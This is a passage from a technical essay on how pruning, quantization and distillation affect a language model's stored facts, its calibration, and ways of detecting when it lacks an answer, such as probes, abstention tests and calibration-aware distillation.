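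Pretraining also teaches a model something about which names are familiar, because it has to predict names as well as facts. Allen-Zhu and Li drew their 10 million people from 160 million possible names. By their accounting, learning which names occurred takes about log₂ 16, or 4 bits, per person, almost as much as the 4.3 bits for awareness at a 5% error rate. Ordinary training may therefore already store much of the information a model needs to recognize people. But recognizing a name doesn't mean knowing the fact in question. If compression removes Ayrton's birthday but leaves her name familiar, that familiarity is a misleading sign that the model knows her birthday.

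Rules take up memory too. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, extend the theory to a world that contains both arbitrary facts and rules for deriving new ones. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, for example, a model can work out that Carol is Alice's grandmother without storing it separately. In their analysis, a model that accepts every true arbitrary fact must also accept at least this share of false ones:

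2^(−(C − R − G)/n)

C is the number of bits the model retains from its training data, R is the part used for rules, G is the part that records which examples it happened to see, and n is the number of arbitrary facts. Suppose a model has 10 million bits for 2 million facts. If all of them store facts, each fact gets 5 bits and the minimum is about 3%. If rules take 4 million, only 3 bits per fact remain and the minimum rises to 12.5%.

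In experiments on artificial data resembling family trees, Xu and colleagues kept the number of training facts fixed and increased the number of rules from 16 to 6,400. Models of a given size accepted more false claims as the rules increased, though larger models were less affected. This is a reason to be careful about filling a small model with many specialized skills. A rule for judging familiarity should still be a good use of memory, since it can apply to so many facts. The theory doesn't establish whether training will produce such a rule, so that has to be tested on real models.

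### How pruning affects answers

Early evidence suggested that facts are among the first things compression removes. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin et al., 2023) reports that fact recall deteriorates before in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a task or information from the prompt. A model that keeps this ability may still be good at using documents it receives.

Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested factual recall in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*. They removed half the weights of Llama-3-8B with two methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, which use a small sample of text to decide which weights matter least. (The "calibration" in the title refers to this sample, not to the model's confidence.) They then asked questions without supplying any documents and scored the answers by their word overlap with the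 correct ones.

In English, the score fell from 38.3 to 18–20, depending on the method and the language of the sample. In German, it fell from 26.8 to 5–11, and in Arabic from 8.9 to between 0.1 and 3.5. Using a sample in the language of the questions helped in some cases, but scores stayed far below the originals. A developer who tests a pruned model only in English could miss much larger relative losses in other languages.

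Multiple-choice scores fell much less. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions in English, the same model's accuracy dropped from 75.9% to 65–69% after pruning with SparseGPT. The two tests contain different questions, though, so some of the difference may come from the subject matter.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, remove this difficulty by asking the same questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They used Wanda to prune half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then looked at questions the original model had answered correctly in both forms. The pruned model still picked the right answer from a list but no longer gave it when asked openly for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

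Often the right answer had only dropped in the model's ranking, with its first token typically third or fourth among the next-token candidates. On a subset of the questions, the share answered correctly with greedy decoding fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share with at least one correct answer in ten samples barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one worked example to the prompt also recovered many answers. In Swahili, it reduced the gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 percentage points to 5.5.

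Wen and colleagues supplied a passage with each question, so the pruned models could read the answer instead of recalling it. Their results show that multiple-choice tests can hide a failure to answer, but they do not show that pruned models still store the facts they fail to produce. Kurz and colleagues found much lower scores without passages, which could reflect lost facts, correct answers that the models now ranked lower, or both. Repeating the ten-sample test without passages would help to distinguish these explanations.

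The pattern also varies among small models, and size alone doesn't predict what a multiple-choice test will miss. In the Qwen3 family, only the 8B and 14B models clearly lost more on open questions than on multiple choice, while smaller ones lost at least as much on multiple choice. But Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, showed a larger gap than the 8B Qwen model.

A correct answer that slips down the ranking is a problem for boundary awareness, because a question the model used to answer reliably is now one it gets right only on some attempts. If its confidence doesn't fall too, it will give wrong answers as firmly as it did when it was reliable.

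### How compression affects confidence

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) measured how removing whole attention layers affects a model's confidence. These layers are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. The researchers removed up to 16 of them from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, starting with the layers that changed their input least.

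Accuracy held up fairly well at first. Mistral 7B scored 80.9% on ARC-Easy before pruning, 79.8% with 8 of its 32 attention layers removed and 76.1% with 12 removed. Calibration was more fragile, and worsened in 14 of the 15 combinations of a model with a question-answering test. Calibration can worsen without any change in accuracy. For example, if the probability a model gives its preferred option falls from 90% to 60%, it still chooses that option.

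The paper also reports that calibration often fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not. This happened with every combination on tests of sentiment and of the relation between texts, but with only 5 of the 15 on question answering. For factual questions, the evidence that calibration tends to get worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it becomes erratic.

A better calibration score doesn't always mean a better model either. The Qwen models' calibration error on sentiment tests fell after pruning, but Tropeano and colleagues suggest this may be because confidence and accuracy both declined. They didn't measure discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which matters more for deciding when to abstain.

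Quantization can also reduce how much a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li found that reducing weights from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference to capacity, even in models that were already full. Reducing them to 4 bits cut the peak from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. By these figures, a 2-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits could hold about 1.4 billion bits of facts, while a 1-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits could hold 2 billion. Both take up about 1 gigabyte, so a developer who cares mainly about facts might do better with the smaller model at higher precision. This comparison relies on one quantization method and on models filled to capacity, so other methods or less full models may lose less.

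Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test whether the quantized models became less confident about the facts they had lost. If 4-bit storage reduced the memory for awareness in the same proportion as the memory for facts, the 4.3 bits per item would fall to about 1.5, and the minimum rate of false acceptance under the membership bound would rise from 5% to 35%. Quantization might affect the two differently, but this example shows why a small drop in benchmark accuracy is not enough reassurance.

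These pruning experiments left out the retraining that developers commonly do afterwards. Retraining may repair some of the damage, but it also changes the model's confidence again. A developer who prunes, distils and then quantizes should therefore test the model after each step with the same open questions, asked without documents in every language the model will serve. Sampling several answers per question will show whether the model has lost an answer or only ranks it lower. The developer should also measure calibration and discrimination each time, and set the threshold for abstaining using the final version at the precision users will run.

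## Testing for an internal signal

A distilled model can lose an answer without becoming less confident, so what it writes may not show where its knowledge ends. It may still have an internal signal that separates what it knows from what it doesn't, which later training could teach it to use. Without such a signal, training can only teach the model to abstain at random or on certain kinds of question.

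In an early Anthropic study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer, then asked it whether the answer was true. They used the probability it assigned to "True", or P(True), as a measure of its confidence. P(True) was more accurate and better calibrated in larger models, and it improved further when they showed the model several of its own attempts before it judged one. They also cite an analysis of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, in which calibration improved with model size.

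Because P(True) is an output, a small model's poor result could mean either that the model has no internal signal or that the signal doesn't reach its output. A probe on the activations can help tell these apart.

### Building a probe

A developer starts with questions labelled as known or unknown to the model under test. The model reads each question once, and the developer records the activations at the last token, when the model has processed the whole question but hasn't begun to answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, this gives 2,048 numbers for each of 28 layers, plus another 2,048 for the input to the first layer.

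The developer then trains a separate linear classifier for each layer:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for known questions and low for unknown ones. The classifier is deliberately simple because a more powerful one might learn to identify hard questions on its own.

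Even a linear probe can memorize its training questions if it has thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) therefore compressed each list of activations to 16 numbers before training the probe. The test questions should also come from topics that aren't in the training set. If a random split puts a question about a film's director in the training set and one about its release year in the test set, the probe can succeed by memorizing the film.

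The developer should choose the layer without looking at the test results. Kazei points out that taking the best of 29 layers makes a probe look slightly useful even when there is no signal to find. The labels should also come from the model's own answers. Servedio et al. (2025) warn that many earlier studies trained probes on artificial true and false statements, which limits how well their results apply to text the model writes itself.

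Aijaz and colleagues followed most of this recipe with 5,000 facts from their map of Arab culture, divided equally between Arabic and English and between known and unknown. They tested each probe on facts left out of its training, though they didn't hold out whole topics. They also ran controls to check for simpler explanations:

- With shuffled labels, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, so the procedure doesn't produce a signal from nothing.
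- The input to the first layer also gave about 0.5. This is as it should be, since the last token belongs to the chat format and is the same for every question.
- Question length alone gave at most 0.58, and the popularity of the Wikipedia page at most 0.60.
- For Gemma-4-31B, using known and unknown questions of matching length reduced the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.831.

These controls rule out length and page views as the main explanation, but not topic or wording. If a model answers questions about cities more accurately than questions about poets, a probe could score well by detecting whether a question is about a city or a poet.

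### The evidence by model size

In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) trained probes on four Pythia models and two Gemma 2 models, using facts about football players, films, cities and songs. They reported that the probe's gain in accuracy over always choosing the more common label grew with model size in the Pythia family.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Probe accuracy | Gain (points) | AUROC |
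|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.0 | 0.551 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 80.3% | 83.1% | 2.8 | 0.842 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 74.6% | 82.7% | 8.1 | 0.857 |
| Pythia 12B | 67.4% | 79.4% | 12.0 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.9% | 82.0% | 31.1 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.4% | 82.9% | 26.5 | 0.903 |

The gain grows with model size mainly because the baseline falls. Small Pythia models know so few of the facts that always guessing "unknown" is usually right, whereas the 12B model's facts divide more evenly between known and unknown. The AUROC doesn't depend on this balance. Most of its rise comes between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and it barely changes from there to 12 billion. Tamoyan and colleagues also tested the 1.4B model at intervals during pretraining and found that the signal appeared early and soon levelled off.

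However, they defined "known" loosely, counting a fact as known if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely tokens than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. A model could rank the right name 400th and still count as knowing it. The probe may therefore detect whether the model rates the right answer as plausible, which is less useful than detecting whether it will give that answer.

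In the study of Arab culture, the AUROC fell as models got larger: 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. This doesn't contradict the Pythia results. Only the two Gemma models belong to the same family, so the comparison by size depends on one pair. Aijaz and colleagues also used a much stricter definition of "known" and a different set of facts for each model's probe. The 31B model knows more obscure facts than the 12B model, and those facts may be more similar to the ones it doesn't know.

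Their figures also come only from clear-cut cases. They compared known questions with questions the model got wrong in all eight attempts, and left out everything in between. A live system would also face those in-between questions, which the probe would probably rank less accurately.

A deployed probe would also face a different mix of questions from the one in its test set. Suppose a probe accepts 90% of known questions and 10% of unknown ones. On a test set split equally between the two, 90% of the questions it accepts are known. If only 70 of 1,000 questions are known, it accepts 63 of those and 93 of the other 930, so about 60% of the questions it accepts are unknown. A stricter threshold would reduce that share but also lower coverage. A developer should therefore set the threshold using a mix of known and unknown questions that matches what users will ask.

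Other measures of a probe can improve as models get larger for reasons unrelated to the signal. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) trained probes to predict whether Qwen3 models would solve maths problems. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, improved from 0.157 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 at 14 billion. Part of that improvement may come from the larger model solving more problems. A probe that always predicts the model's overall success rate would score 0.21 if that rate were 70%, and 0.09 if it were 90%.

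So a model with one or two billion parameters can have a useful signal, and there is no consistent evidence that the signal gets much stronger in larger models. Gemma 2 2B had a higher AUROC than a Pythia model six times its size. It is also more relevant here because, unlike the Pythia models, it was distilled.

A probe may need retraining if the prompt changes. When Tamoyan and colleagues added a question before the sentence that Gemma 2 2B had to complete, the existing probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 76%. When they instead added other facts about the same person or thing, it fell to 65%. The AUROC fell less, to 0.856 and 0.771, so some of the loss in accuracy came from a threshold that didn't suit the new prompts.

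### What a probe adds to the model's own output

An accurate probe may rely on information that is also available in the model's output probabilities, so its accuracy doesn't show that the information is hidden. Output probabilities are easier to read than activations, and they are sometimes available when activations are not.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared internal probes with the models' own answers by asking Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The 0.6B model answered yes every time, so it scored 50%.

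A model choosing between yes and no computes a raw score for each word. The margin is the yes score minus the no score, and the model says yes if the margin is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 5, and two invalid ones have margins of 4 and 2. The model says yes to all four, but the valid conclusions have higher margins, so a threshold of 4.5 would separate them from the invalid ones.

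Something similar happened in the 0.6B model. Its margins were all positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but they ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. The table compares the margin with a probe at three sizes. Villuri and colleagues tested both the probe and the adjusted threshold on argument forms they had not used to fit them.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
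|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Gain from the probe | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy of the margin with an adjusted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Adjusting one number raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly because it moved the margins back towards zero. The 8B model's problem was instead that 113 of its written answers contained neither "yes" nor "no".

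The smallest model already had a misplaced threshold before post-training, while the 4B model did not. A developer of a very small model should therefore check the threshold before concluding that the model can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. But the threshold adjustment depends on the prompt. When Villuri and colleagues applied it to a differently worded prompt whose margins were shifted by two standard deviations, accuracy was only 63–75%.

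A probe may add more when a model has to recall a fact than when it has to check a logical argument. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse was or who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and compared how well different scores ranked right answers above wrong ones. A probe did better than the answer's probability or P(True) in every model, with an average relative improvement of 40% (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

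A misplaced threshold can't explain this result, because the comparison is between answers to the same question. Training might explain some of it, since the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds and the output scores were used without any such training. The study also measured whether a model can recognize the right answer among candidates, which isn't quite the same as whether the model can tell if it can answer the question.

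The size of the gap also depends on the choice of output score. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that, across language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, a linear model trained on activations often estimated less common statistics better than the language model's written answers did. Written answers are a weak comparison, since the 0.6B Qwen model's margins contained a good deal of useful information even though its written answers contained none.

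*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) averaged the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers to fifty questions, then scored new answers by how far their activations pointed in the same direction. On tests of science and general knowledge, this score beat the probability of the answer's text by up to 32 percentage points in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. But the probability of a text also depends on its length and on how common its words are.

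A fair test adds the activations to the best available output scores and measures the improvement. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this with a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a knowledge base, it raised the AUROC by only 0.002 and 0.004, because the output scores were already close to perfect.

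It makes sense for the developer of a small model to try the output first, with a threshold fitted to the prompt. For an open question such as Ayrton's date of birth, which has no yes-or-no margin, the developer can ask the model for a date and then ask whether that date is correct. A probe is worth adding if it does better than the output on new questions. The results from *Inside-Out* suggest it might for factual recall, particularly in some model families.

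### Asking the same question twice

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) proposes a test for multiple-choice questions that works when developers can see only a model's written answers. The model answers once with the original options and again with "I don't know" inserted at a random position among them. The system keeps the answer if it is the same both times and abstains if it changes in any way.

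Second Guess was tested on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Without it, the models got about 60 of every 100 questions right and 40 wrong. With it, they got about 50 right and 20 wrong, and the system abstained on the other 30. It withheld half of the wrong answers but only about a sixth of the right ones. Selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, fell from 40% to about 29%. Abstaining on 30 questions at random would have left it at 40%.

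This signal is real but fairly weak. Since the test gives only two levels of confidence, we can calculate its AUROC from these figures, and it is about 0.67. Under the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, with one point lost per error, the average score for 100 questions rises from about 20 to 30. With nine points lost per error, it rises from about −302 to −131, which is still much worse than never answering.

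The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one test, Qwen3-4B changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to other options. The useful signal was therefore that its answers changed, not that it chose "I don't know". Inserting an option also changes the order and lettering of the others, which may be enough to change a guess. Repeating the test with an irrelevant fifth option would show whether the words "I don't know" matter.

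Second Guess may be particularly useful after fine-tuning. A competing method, which abstains when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, became much less useful once fine-tuning had made the models more confident. In the two fine-tuned models, Second Guess still reduced the combined share of wrong answers and needlessly withheld right ones by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with about 9.6 before fine-tuning. It brought no improvement for Qwen3-4B on a test of common sense, where the model already got about 85% right.

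### Self-knowledge or recognition of obscure questions

All these signals could arise without the model having any information about itself. A model might learn from its training text that questions about minor officials are more obscure than questions about capitals. Since it tends to get obscure questions wrong, a probe that detects obscurity will predict many of its errors. A person who had never seen the model could also predict many of them by reading the questions.

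Kazei designed a test to separate these explanations. Its 784 questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and facts from after the training data ended. Without the obscure facts, a probe could succeed by detecting that a question mentions a recent year. One obscure question is who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently gives another name.

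Kazei also trained classifiers that had no access to the activations. They used the words of the question, its length, any year it mentioned, its subject and the type of fact. A probe counts as evidence of self-knowledge only if it predicts the model's errors better than the best of these classifiers.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe had little advantage. It was 2.4 percentage points more accurate on all questions and 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure ones alone, both within the 3 to 6 point variation between test runs. The model's refusals also followed the wording of the question. All 147 refusals were on questions about facts from after the training data ended, even though the model got two-thirds of the obscure older questions wrong.

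For Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, the probe was 21 to 25 points more accurate than the best text classifier on two standard sets of trivia questions. When Kazei trained the probe on one set and tested it on the other, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label. A probe that had merely learned which topics were hard in one set would probably have done much worse. Probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of their advantage in the same test.

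This is encouraging for distillation because it shows that a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, can have a strong internal signal after being pruned and distilled. It doesn't show that either step helped, and Gemma 2 2B, which is also distilled, had a signal that transferred poorly. Size probably doesn't explain the difference, because the probe's advantage changed by less than 2 points between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Kazei notes that Meta's post-training for Llama 3 included refusals for questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This training might have strengthened the signal, but comparing finished models can't establish that. Qwen3-1.7B judged all the answers, and it may have graded Llama's less reliably than its own.

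Question difficulty explained much of the apparent signal in another study too. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Using activations as well as output probabilities to predict whether answers were correct raised the AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also included features of the question, the gain fell to about 0.05, too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

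Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for difficulty. In that study, a probe combined with the baseline identified the right answer in 69% of pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline alone. But in most pairs the conclusion came later in the right answer, so the probe may have detected this difference in timing.

For factual recall, a developer can instead compare different facts about the same subject. In the data from Tamoyan and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B recalled some facts but not others about 1,865 of 3,669 people, places and works. A probe that responds only to familiar names can't distinguish the recalled facts from the others. Both groups would need the same types of question, since a model may recall nationalities more reliably than dates, whoever the person is.

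Distillation allows a further control because the developer has both a teacher and a student. The developer selects questions that the teacher answers reliably, then trains two probes to predict which ones the student will get wrong, one on the student's activations and one on the teacher's. Both models receive the same questions, so the activations of either can reflect how obscure a topic is. If the student's activations predict its errors better, they probably contain information about its own knowledge. If the teacher's activations predict them equally well, the student's probe may only be detecting obscurity. Such a probe could still filter out many questions the student would get wrong, but not those about familiar people whose details the student has lost.

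## Distilling without copying the teacher's confidence

A teacher can be confident about a fact because it has stored that fact. If distillation passes on the confidence without the fact, the student becomes overconfident, even if it had a useful internal signal beforehand. Whether this happens depends partly on how training measures the difference between the two models and partly on which words the student has to match.

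### Forward and reverse KL divergence

At each position in a text, distillation compares the teacher's next-token probabilities with the student's and adjusts the student to reduce the difference. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, then

forward KL = Σ p · ln(p/q)

reverse KL = Σ q · ln(q/p)

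The sum covers every possible token, and both divergences are zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Forward KL is large when the teacher gives a token high probability and the student gives it little, and reverse KL is large when the student's probability is high and the teacher's is low.

Suppose Ayrton's birthday could only be 28 April or 12 June, and the teacher gives 28 April a probability of 90%. The table shows both divergences for three possible students. It also shows how strongly each divergence pulls the student towards 28 April, measured by how fast the divergence falls as the student's raw score for that date rises.

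| Student's probability for 28 April | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Pull from forward KL | Pull from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 3.82 | 2.22 | 0.89 | 0.067 |
| 0.01% | 7.96 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.0011 |

When the student is undecided, the two pulls are similar. When it gives the right date a probability of 1%, forward KL pulls 13 times as hard as reverse KL, and at 0.01% it pulls nearly 800 times as hard. The forward pull is p − q, while the reverse pull is q(1 − q) times the difference between the two models' log odds, so the reverse pull almost vanishes when q is close to zero. A student that gives the right date almost no probability will therefore learn it very slowly under reverse KL, even though the divergence is large.

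In their summary of earlier research, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026, *Distillation Traps and Guards*) describe a drawback of forward KL for small students. A student that lacks the capacity to match the teacher's whole distribution may spread its probability too widely and produce invalid text. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the teacher's most likely outputs, which is one reason developers often choose it.

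### Reverse KL transfers skills better than facts

On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, usually uses reverse KL. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested what a student gains from it. To control what each model knew, they used tables of random digits in place of facts. Each table assigns an output digit to each of the 100 pairs of input digits. Since no rule connects the entries, a model has to memorize them. For each question, the model applies one table to two four-digit numbers, position by position.

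Tang and Yang taught the student 20 tables, held back five, and taught it to do chains of lookups, where each step uses the result of the step before. It could not yet do branching calculations, which require working out separate parts, storing the results and combining them later. They then made teachers by training copies of this student on the five missing tables, on branching calculations, or on both. An unchanged copy served as a control.

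They ran this experiment on four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. Students of the teacher that had learned branching solved 79.10% of problems on average, even though neither teacher nor student had seen problems with those structures in training. Students of the unchanged copy solved 0.72%. Facts transferred much less well. Students of the teacher that knew the missing tables got 13.12% of single lookups right, compared with 0.03% for the control. They got only 0.54% of chains of such lookups right. One student still wrote out every step in the correct format, but most of the digits it looked up were wrong.

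Forward KL restored much of the missing transfer. On the held-back tables, Qwen3-4B got 54.10% right with forward KL, compared with 10.95% with reverse KL. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 94.10% and 32.95%. Whether the student or the teacher had written the training text made almost no difference. On branching, Qwen3-4B scored about the same with forward KL (76.4%) as with reverse KL (76.8%). ToDi, a method that mixes the two divergences token by token, did better on both tests, with 64.3% on facts and 86.4% on branching.

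Tang and Yang also tried reverse KL on real questions. They trained a teacher on 809 questions about events and facts from 2026, after which it answered 84.55% of them correctly. After distillation on the same questions, the student's accuracy fell slightly, from 11.25% to 9.64%. With a different teacher, the student's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 17.41% to 23.88%.

Limited capacity can't explain why the random tables failed to transfer. The five missing tables contain 500 random digits, or about 1,660 bits, which is negligible for any of these models. Each teacher was also the same size as its student, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a large teacher knows far more than its student can store. In a student with no spare capacity, forward KL might add some facts at the expense of others.

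Reverse KL seems to leave the student's factual knowledge roughly as it was, so a map of what the student knows, made before distillation, may still be fairly accurate afterward. After training with forward KL, a developer should expect the boundary of the student's knowledge to have moved and make a new map.

### Whether abstention transfers like a skill

To follow the rule "say so if you don't know," a model has to recognize which facts it lacks, and the teacher's answers contain no information about which facts the student lacks. Abstention still looks like a skill, since the rule applies to any question, and a student might learn to follow it by consulting its own internal signal of what it knows. But it might instead just learn which kinds of question the teacher declines.

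Tang and Yang didn't test abstention, but their random tables would suit such a test. A researcher could give the teacher and the student partly different tables, and train the teacher to say "I don't know" about any table it wasn't given. Distillation would use only tables that both models were given or that neither was, so the teacher's behaviour would always be right for the student too. The test would use tables that only the teacher was given. If the student abstained on these, it would have learned to use its own signal of what it knows.

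The direction of KL would probably matter here too. If a student almost never says "I don't know", reverse KL will hardly pull it towards saying so, as in the bottom row of the table of divergences. The developer might have to start with forward KL or ordinary training on examples of abstention.

Some evidence suggests that smaller models can learn to abstain through distillation when the answer depends on a supplied text. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used SQuAD2.0, a set of reading questions in which some passages don't contain the answer. They distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B, and Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows how often each model correctly abstained.

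| | Qwen3 pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 55.7% | 46.2% |
| Teacher | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| Student, forward KL | 69.9% | 68.2% |
| Student, reverse KL | 63.1% | 68.7% |
| Student, contrastive method | 71.6% | 73.0% |

The contrastive method adds a weak teacher that is smaller than the student. When the student's probability for a token lies between those of the two teachers, the method moves it towards the strong teacher's and away from the weak teacher's.

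The students became better at choosing when to abstain, not just more cautious. With forward KL, the Llama student's rate of correct abstention rose by 22 percentage points and its overall accuracy by 11.5. About half the test questions are unanswerable, so the extra abstentions account for nearly all of the accuracy gain, and the student's accuracy on the answerable questions must have stayed about the same.

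However, Hou and colleagues' experiment avoids the main difficulty of factual recall. Both models see the same passage, so if the teacher is right to abstain, the student is too. This doesn't hold when they answer from memory.

### How a student learns to assert what it doesn't know

Goldberg's worry that training on unknown answers teaches a student to make things up goes back to John Schulman's 2023 talk. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues tested a version of this idea by fine-tuning a model on a mix of facts it did and didn't know. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them it hallucinated more.

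A simple calculation shows which parts of an answer are most at risk. Suppose a student can't tell Victorian engineers apart, so it has to give the same birth decade probabilities for all of them. Its teacher knows them all and always gives the right decade a probability of 99%. Of these engineers, 70% were born in the 1850s and 30% in the 1860s.

Under forward KL, the student does best by averaging the teacher's probabilities. It gives the 1850s a probability of 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 70%, so it is well calibrated. Under reverse KL, it does best by averaging the log odds. The result is 0.7 · ln 99 − 0.3 · ln 99 ≈ 1.84, or a probability of 86%. The student would still be right 70% of the time, so it would be overconfident by 16 percentage points. If the teacher were 99.9% confident, the student's confidence would rise to 94%.

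Suppose the teacher adds "I'm 99% sure" to each answer. The student learns to write these words under either divergence, because they are the same for every engineer and averaging leaves them unchanged. It learns assertive phrases such as "She was born in" for the same reason. The student's probabilities for the two decades could still be a good guide to its accuracy, even if its wording expressed near certainty.

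The calculation suggests that stated confidence needs separate treatment, although real student models don't treat all unfamiliar people alike and stop training before they reach the ideal solution. Forward KL may help keep answer probabilities realistic, but it can't correct a statement that is the same in every example.

### The mismatch in mathematical terms

Zhang and colleagues analyse a related mismatch in which the teacher and student are the same model. The student sees only the question, X, while the teacher also sees extra information, Z, such as a worked solution. Let R be 1 if an answer is right and 0 otherwise. The student's chance of success is μ(X) = P(R = 1 | X), and the teacher's is μ_T(X, Z) = P(R = 1 | X, Z). They prove three propositions:

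- If the extra information helps to predict whether the answer is right, no rule that uses only the question can reproduce the teacher's chance of success. The best estimate, judged by average squared error, is the student's own chance, μ(X). It still leaves an error of E[Var(μ_T(X, Z) | X)], which is greater than zero.
- If the extra information helps to predict the text of the answer, A, the teacher's distribution is more concentrated on average: E[H(A | X, Z)] < H(A | X). Here H is entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability.
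- If developers choose extra information that makes the teacher more likely to be right, its chance of success is too high a target for the student on average: E[μ_T(X, Z) − μ(X)] > 0.

Only the last proposition directly implies overconfidence. The result about the best estimate is rather encouraging, because a student that learned that estimate would be calibrated. The entropy result describes the teacher, so Zhang and colleagues need a further argument about reverse KL to conclude that the student also becomes too concentrated.

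The same reasoning applies to a larger teacher if Z stands for the facts that only the teacher has stored. In that case, even a perfectly calibrated teacher's confidence is a poor guide to how confident the student should be.

### Replacing the teacher's confidence

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called calibration-aware on-policy distillation, or CaOPD. It keeps the teacher's guidance on how to answer but replaces the confidence with the student's own success rate. For each training question, it works as follows:

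1. The student answers the question several times without the extra information. The default is eight.
2. A program checks the answers and calculates the share that are right, μ̂ = (number right) ÷ (number of attempts).
3. The student writes another answer with a stated confidence, and the program replaces that confidence with μ̂.
4. The program makes the same replacement in the extra information that the teacher sees.
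5. Both models score the revised text token by token, and training reduces the reverse KL between them.

Suppose a student gives Ayrton's birthday correctly in one of eight attempts, then writes "12 June. Confidence: 0.95". The program changes 0.95 to 0.125 before training. As the student improves, the program samples new answers, so the target changes with the student's ability.

With one attempt, the success rate can only be 0 or 1, so the student never trains on an intermediate value. Zhang and colleagues found that the student stayed overconfident with four or fewer attempts, and that more than eight brought little further benefit.

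Where no program can check the answers, the method compares the student's attempts with an answer from the better-informed teacher. On chemistry questions, this gave Qwen3-8B an expected calibration error of 0.271, nearly as good as the 0.266 it reached when a program checked the answers. But if the teacher is wrong, a student that agrees with it would learn to be confident in the same mistake.

The success rate is also measured per question, not per answer. If the student gets a question right half the time, its confidence target is 0.5 after both right and wrong attempts. This works for deciding which questions the student should attempt, but it gives the student little direct training in telling a good answer from a bad one on the same question.

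### What happened to confidence in the experiments

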